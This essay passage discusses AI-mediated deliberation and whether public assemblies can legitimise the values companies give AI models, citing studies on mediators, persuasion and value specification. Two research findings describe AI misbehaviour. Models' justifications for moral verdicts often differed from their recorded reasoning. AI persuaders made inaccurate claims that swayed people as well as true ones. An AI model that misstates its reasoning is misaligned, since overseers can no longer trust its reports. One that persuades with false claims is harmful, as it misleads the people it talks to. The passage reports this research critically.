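The evidence for the last three changes was weaker, and opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that statements slanted towards one side had caused the changes, so they suggest that the exchange of views caused them. They cannot show that the reasons were good, because the system does not check facts. If everyone in a group believes something false, the system may draft a clear and popular statement of that false belief.

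Participants never spoke to one another, and it is disputed whether the procedure deserves Habermas's name. They could not ask the author of a criticism what she meant, but they also could not interrupt her or talk for longer than she did. These limits would have helped the women in Karpowitz's groups.

### Newer systems

The test with 200 people was a replication by the same team. Other researchers have since mostly built and tested different systems instead of repeating the experiment, with mixed results.

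Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared an AI mediator with inexperienced human mediators and with no mediator. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the humans did. It also suggested more trade-offs, and there was weak evidence that it helped people find deals that benefited both sides. This is useful help with bargaining rather than with reaching an agreement in Habermas's sense.

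*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested a language model as a facilitator in live conversations where groups of three decided how to allocate money to charity. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two kinds of AI facilitation. People felt slightly more heard without one, at 4.5 against 4.4. Good ratings for an AI mediator therefore mean little unless researchers also report how people rate a conversation without it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of such tools, reports that certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation.

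In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who created the Habermas Machine, also point out that designers can give a minority more weight by changing how the machine combines the predicted rankings. An earlier version could select either the statement with the most total support or the one that the most dissatisfied member disliked least. Designers therefore have to choose between the total and the lowest score, as the siblings did, and they have to choose before any participant has written anything.

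Others want participants to have more control over how the machine uses their words. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a system that would show which contributions influenced each clause of a statement. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and each statement would have to list any unresolved conflicts. Nobody has tested this design yet. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, would use such statements only to help people understand what they and others think, and warn against making them binding.

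Some designers have given up the search for a common statement. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that people will find a middle ground on questions like abortion. Their prototype, CONSIDER, presents one user with a serious case for the opposing view to help her understand her own view better, whether or not she changes it. She can practise without risking a quarrel, but she hears the argument from a model instead of a person who holds the view.

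In the Habermas Machine, a language model can read thousands of opinions in seconds, but people still have to write them, read the drafts and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore gives each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. Chloe would no longer need to find the time or the courage to argue with her father, but her representative might agree to something she would have refused.

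## Can deliberation make the values given to powerful AI legitimate?

If Chloe's AI representative accepts a rule she would have refused, she can at least tell her family that it did not speak for her. She has no similar remedy against the values a developer gives a model. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether she owes her father anything, and it urges her to forgive him. It will give much the same advice to anyone who asks in similar words, because somebody at the company either chose this or failed to notice it.

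### The case for a fair procedure

People disagree about what children owe their parents, and many will still disagree after careful thought. A model has to respond to Chloe somehow, and refusing to answer is also a response. The engineers who trained it know more about language models than she does, but that doesn't give them the right to settle the question for her or her father. If nobody has that right, the argument goes, the people who have to live with such models should choose the models' values through a procedure that is fair to all of them.

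Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made an influential version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The paper first distinguishes several things a developer might align a model with. Suppose Ben asks a model to write a message telling his sister Ana that he will stop paying. His instruction is to write the message, and his intention may be to end a quarrel. His revealed preferences, shown by his past choices, may favour the harshest draft. His ideal preferences are the ones he would have if calm and well informed, and it may be in his interest to stay on good terms with Ana. None of these has to take her into account. Gabriel recommends principles that combine such considerations with moral values.

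He then argues that theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true moral principles. He considers three ways to find fair principles. Theorists could start from ideas that people with different beliefs already accept, such as human rights, ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or combine everyone's views by voting or a similar method.

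Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply the argument to two popular targets, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They find both incomplete. For example, an answer that helps Ben may harm Ana, and the word "helpful" does not specify how much her interests should count. They also think the usual justifications for these targets are wrong because they leave out the need to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They would align AI with principles that result from fair processes, so a model that pleases Ben may still be misaligned if it treats Ana unfairly.

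This requires less than discourse ethics, though it sounds similar. Under a fair process, Ana can accept a principle she voted against, much as the daughter who earns 101,000 euros can accept the income limit. Gabriel's argument is therefore about political legitimacy more than moral validity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a stricter, contractualist approach, on which developers must be able to justify a system's goals and standards to each person with a stake in it, on grounds nobody can reasonably reject. That is close to Forst's test, and it raises the worry that people may never agree.

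However, this argument doesn't show that a fair procedure has the authority to choose values for everyone, even if no developer does. If a company drew its principles from a hat, the procedure would be fair, but nobody would feel bound by the result. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that agreeing on a process addresses only one source of misalignment. A company might adopt the public's principle that a model should not waste users' time, but still earn more when users keep talking to it. To find out whether deliberation could make an AI's values legitimate, we need to apply the conditions for a legitimate procedure to existing companies and models.

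### Who is affected by a model that people use everywhere?

The German law on parental support binds a definite group of people, whereas a chatbot binds nobody but affects its users, the people they ask it about, and people whose work it does. If an office uses a model to assess applications for care, the model also affects applicants who never chose to use one. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that AI has to meet a standard of public justification when it helps to run the basic institutions that distribute rights and opportunities. This is a sensible place to begin, because an applicant can't go to a different office, while someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another.

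The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from Gabriel's idea of a fair procedure and asks how it should treat people whose claims differ in strength. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If so, a sample that mirrors the whole population may be unfair, because it gives the applicant for care no more say than someone the model hardly affects. But someone has to judge whose claims are strong, and the people who could best correct a mistake may be those the organisers left out. No procedure can entirely avoid this circularity. Organisers can reduce the harm by publishing their reasons for choosing whom to invite and by letting those they left out object.

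Deliberation is also hard to extend to large numbers of people. Tessler and colleagues describe a "trilemma" that Fishkin identified. A society wants everyone's voice to count equally, as many people as possible to take part, and participants to think carefully about the issues, but it can usually achieve only two of these at once. A mass vote counts many people equally but doesn't require them to deliberate. Large online forums contain some deliberation, but organised groups can dominate them. A deliberative poll treats a few hundred people equally and gives them time to think, but leaves out everybody else. Language models could ease the problem because they can process what millions of people write, but Chloe also wants the people who disagree with her to answer her objection.

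Companies might reduce the scale by letting values vary from place to place. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the principles for an aligned system should come from fair social deliberation and may differ to some degree with local customs and contexts. This would spare people in Senegal from living with principles that Americans had chosen. It could also entrench customs that make some people suffer. In the town where daughters have always nursed their parents, a model that followed local opinion would tell Ana to stop complaining about her brother.

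### Does the public's answer bind the company?

AI companies have usually promised the public much less than Ireland's parliament promised its assembly. Anthropic took one principle from the public's constitution, and OpenAI's staff chose which of the changes suggested by its survey to adopt.

The people with the final say in these companies do not answer to the public. A trust whose members cannot own shares in Anthropic elects most of the company's board, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Both arrangements limit investors' power, but the public elects neither the trustees nor the foundation's directors. If a company ignored an assembly, the assembly's members could complain to journalists but could not vote anyone out.

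The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández suspects that companies benefit from such projects whatever the public says. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, he argues that Google's publications on the Habermas Machine also work as marketing, because people who see AI as less risky demand less regulation. This is his interpretation, and he has no evidence of Google's motives. One can judge a consultation without knowing the motives by asking whether it has ever led the company to do something it did not already want to do.

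A company could bind itself more tightly by promising beforehand to adopt an assembly's proposals unless it publishes a reason for refusing and gives the assembly a chance to reply. OpenAI had a good reason for refusing to let its models tailor political messages, and it would probably have held up in such an exchange.

Even if a company went further and let the assembly decide everything, the assembly would not gain the right to choose values for the rest of the world, because the company never had that right to give. Consulting people cannot turn an invited group into a public authority, though it can make the company's own use of power less arbitrary.

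### Can people reopen the decision?

Habermas defends majority decisions partly because the outvoted minority can try to reverse them later. A developer can quickly rewrite a model's constitution and then train the model further or replace it, which is easier than restoring a valley that parliament has flooded. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may have copied them, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

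Changing the text may also fail to change the model's behaviour as intended. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the human annotators and AI models that apply written principles to judges who apply the law. When two principles conflict, someone has to decide which matters more, and the study found that annotators ranked them differently. Courts limit this discretion through precedents and appeals, but developers have few comparable safeguards. The study concludes that decision-makers cannot steer a model just by defining principles. If an assembly votes to put honesty above kindness, it also needs to see how the model then answers Chloe and be able to object to that answer.

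Another obstacle is speed. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that voters and regulators respond over years or decades, while the technology changes much faster. By the time an assembly has reviewed one model, people may be using its successor and may have come to depend on it. A welfare office that has dismissed the staff who assessed applications cannot easily stop using a model, even if everyone agrees its values were a mistake.

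### Can discussion stay free when AI can persuade?

People who want to reopen a decision have to form their own view of it, and many will use AI to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested how far AI can move opinions. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with either an AI model or a human who argued for it. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Other participants talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. A later experiment did the same with professional fundraisers.

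| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to 1,000 pounds. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they showed no statistically significant improvement. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans.

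AI also did better than human fundraisers when people had money at stake. Participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to fundraisers who had worked for a firm that once raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people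 could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

Nobody threatened these participants, and the AI gave them what looked like reasons. But if false claims persuade as well as true ones, someone's change of mind is poor evidence that she heard a good argument. This matters especially when people are choosing values for AI, because a chatbot they ask for help may come from the company whose power they are supposed to limit. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

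When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but an assembly votes at the end of its last weekend, before the effect has had time to fade. To protect the assembly, the organisers could apply the finding about length and let participants consult AI only through short, slow messages. Or they could have someone check the AI's claims before people rely on them.

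Persuasion can also change the words people use. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot is not a communicative agent in Habermas's sense. If Ben tells Ana that she is right to feel exhausted, she can ask how he knows, what entitles him to judge, and whether he means it. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but it has no experience of the world, no standing as Ana's equal in a shared society, and no feelings to be sincere about. Yet she may come to describe her needs in the words it supplies. If it keeps calling her situation "burnout", she may look for ways to relax instead of asking why her brother does so little. Monti fears that whoever controls such systems could dominate people in a new way, by shaping the language they use to judge their own lives. An assembly that met after years of such conversations might endorse values its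 members had picked up from the models.

### Agreement as a product

Critics of the Habermas Machine think a tool designed to help people agree may damage deliberation. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation, but thinks a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, who is included in it, and how rational it is. On Zaghouani's reading of Volpe, optimising for consensus may conflict fundamentally with deliberation as Habermas understood it, in which people work out their views by communicating with one another.

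Habermas wrote that participants in moral argument aim at agreement, so the machine's aim alone cannot be the problem. The machine differs in how it pursues agreement. Ana tries to convince Chloe by giving her a reason, and has to think again if Chloe refutes it. The machine selects wording by predicting how each of them will rank it, so a vague sentence may do well because each can read it in her own way. In politics, Habermas did not treat consensus as a measure of good debate, and a tool that left voters with two clear and opposed positions might serve his purpose better.

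Palomo Hernández adds that people using the machine can only write and rank opinions in private. He also notes that a language model generated the questions from a small set of examples, and that the designers removed any questions likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a company that prepared questions about its own models this way could leave out those it least wanted people to discuss, such as whether it should build the models at all. Reber similarly calls much of this work an "engineers' democracy" that provides better surveys rather than tools for deliberation.

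Zaghouani also reports a political objection by Álvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who think the search for technical fixes for democracy tends to depoliticise it. Citizens deal with a system one at a time and bypass the parties, unions and movements through which they could put pressure on the powerful. If each of the women at Cornell had typed her experience into a private box, a machine could have produced a considerate summary about tension at work, but the women might never have met, found a name for what was happening to them, or organised against it.

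This objection counts against using such tools in place of politics. It has less force when people use the tools to prepare for politics. A union of care workers could use a mediator to find out what its members think about a model that monitors their visits, and then bargain with their employer. The members would know one another and could reject the summary, unlike participants whom a company has recruited for an hour.

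### Could a model work out what people would agree to?

AI models make many choices too quickly for the people affected to deliberate first. Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that a system should then approximate the agreement those people would reach. They call this resource-rational contractualism, because the system should put more effort into harder or more important cases. Suppose an assistant could reserve every bed in the district's respite homes for Ana's father, and cancel those she turns out not to need. It could follow a simple rule against taking more than one needs. If two families needed the last bed, it might model what each would say to the other.

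Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, say this fits a "soft" version of Habermas's programme. The system anticipates people's objections, whereas Habermas wanted people to make them. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest refocusing the approach on impartial deliberation. They think the modified approach could help both to find principles for AI and to guide a system's moral reasoning.

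An assistant that considers the other families is clearly better than one that grabs the beds. But like Dora at her kitchen table, it can miss objections that any of the people it models would have noticed. Henselmans and colleagues cite Flechtner (2026), who found that simulations by current language models do not meet the standards of deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Young's example of the healthy people who imagined using a wheelchair suggests why this might be hard to fix. A model that has learned from what people write about wheelchair users may reproduce the fears of people who have never used a wheelchair.

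It is also hard to check how a model reached its verdict. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and questioned them about their answers. The models usually defended their answers quite well. But for every model whose justifications the researchers could compare with its recorded reasoning, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. If an assistant tells a disappointed family that they would have agreed to lose the bed, it may have reached the decision by different reasoning.

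Revel and Pénigaud mention a proposal to choose the values themselves by simulating citizens' assemblies and aligning powerful AI with the results. They object that there is no collective will for a simulation to discover, because what a people wants depends partly on the procedure it uses to decide. They recall a story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single voter and works out who should govern. Even if Multivac were always right about how people would have voted, people would no longer be governing themselves. Likewise, nobody else can give Chloe's "yes" for her. A simulation could still suggest objections for a real assembly to consider, since the assembly's members can then say which objections the simulation got wrong.

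### What short principles leave out

Suppose a real assembly agrees that an AI model should "respect family relationships". One member voted for this because her brother had stopped speaking to their mother after a trivial quarrel. Another wanted models to stop telling adopted children that their parents were not their real ones. Neither was thinking of a case like Chloe's, but the model receives only the principle, without their reasons, and may apply it by advising her to forgive her father. Benhabib's complaint about judges who see only a generalised other fits this case well, because the assembly left out the histories that would have shown when the principle applies.

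Edelman and colleagues, several of whom worked on the moral graph, make a similar complaint about what they call "values-as-text". In their example, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam from a model that has been told to be helpful. The model could help him pass by giving him the answers, help him learn by refusing, or explain the ideas and let him work out the answers. The word "helpful" does not settle which is best, so the model falls back on patterns in its training data. Edelman and colleagues also warn that people often contribute slogans, such as "The AI should be fun" from the public's constitution of 2023, and that a model cannot infer from a slogan what the people who wrote it were worried about.

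They propose "thick models of value", which record how values are structured and justified as well as what they are called. Such a model might accept only what people regard as part of living well, and exclude things they want only as a means, such as wealth. It might require a norm to come from a practice that a community actually follows, or test whether a value holds up from many people's points of view. It might also record why people think one value improves on another. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without dictating what they say.

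With such a record, the principle about family relationships would include a note that it was meant to prevent needless estrangement. A model could then use the note to distinguish Chloe's estrangement from the needless kind. The record would preserve the principle's purpose, which Günther thought essential because people can fit a norm to a new case only if they know what it is for.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. It also moves some of the disagreement to an earlier stage, because somebody has to decide what counts as a value before the public can contribute any. If Ana says that what matters to her is 600 euros a month, a designer may classify the money as a mere means, although it is what allows her to sleep. The grammar that defines what counts as a value would therefore need public discussion as well. The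 record of people's values would also omit anything nobody thought to mention. An assembly could reduce this problem by examining a model's answers to many particular people and asking people like them what the answers left out.

### Users, experts and legislators

Letting each user choose a model works well for questions that Habermas would call ethical, but badly when one person's choice affects another. If several companies offered models with different values, a religious family could pick one that encourages duty to parents and Chloe could pick another, without having to agree. But Chloe's father might choose a model that helps him write to her every day under false names. She needs a rule that binds his model too, and she cannot get it by choosing her own. Choice also does little for an applicant for care, who has to accept whichever model the office uses.

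Experts can tell an assembly what a model can do, how it might fail, and what happened when others tried a similar rule. They may also notice consequences that people miss when judging one answer at a time. But Estlund's question to the expert on justice also applies to them. A philosopher who writes a model's constitution may have better moral judgement than most of the model's users, but they still have not authorised her to judge on their behalf.

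Other critics care less about who chooses the values than about whether they are correct. Building a cruel model would be wrong even if everyone in an assembly approved of cruelty to some outsider. *Justice After Identity* (2026) says more generally that people's preferences are evidence about how to align AI, but not the final standard. That is true, and it is a reason to protect basic rights from any assembly's vote. But the same work says people need some procedure for evaluating preferences and telling legitimate differences from preventable harm. Even someone who is certain of the correct values has to justify them to people who are equally certain of different ones.

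In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that where people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI neither give enough reason to think a model's controversial answers are right nor make them politically legitimate. A developer could respond by having its models set out the arguments on such questions without taking sides. This would often be wise, but someone would still have to decide which questions are open. Chloe, for example, would not want a model to give a balanced account of whether her father had been entitled to beat her.

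Ordinary legislation has the authority that companies and their assemblies lack. Citizens can vote for the people who make the law, courts can enforce it, and a later parliament can repeal it. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield argues that groups come to share a sense of what is acceptable through social processes and institutions, and law is one of the most developed of these. But a parliament acts slowly and has no authority over most of the people who use a model in other countries. It can forbid models to deceive voters, or require that people be able to appeal when a model rejects their application for care, but it could hardly specify how a model should talk to Chloe about forgiveness.

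Legislators could, however, give deliberation some of the authority it lacks when a company organises it. They could require the developers of the most widely used models to put contested principles to an independently recruited assembly, show its members how the models behave, and publish a reply to each proposal. They could also let a regulator reject poor replies. Voters could change the system, and people abroad could at least submit objections or press their own parliaments to pass similar laws. Chloe might still dislike a chatbot's answer, but she would know who chose the principle behind it and where to complain.
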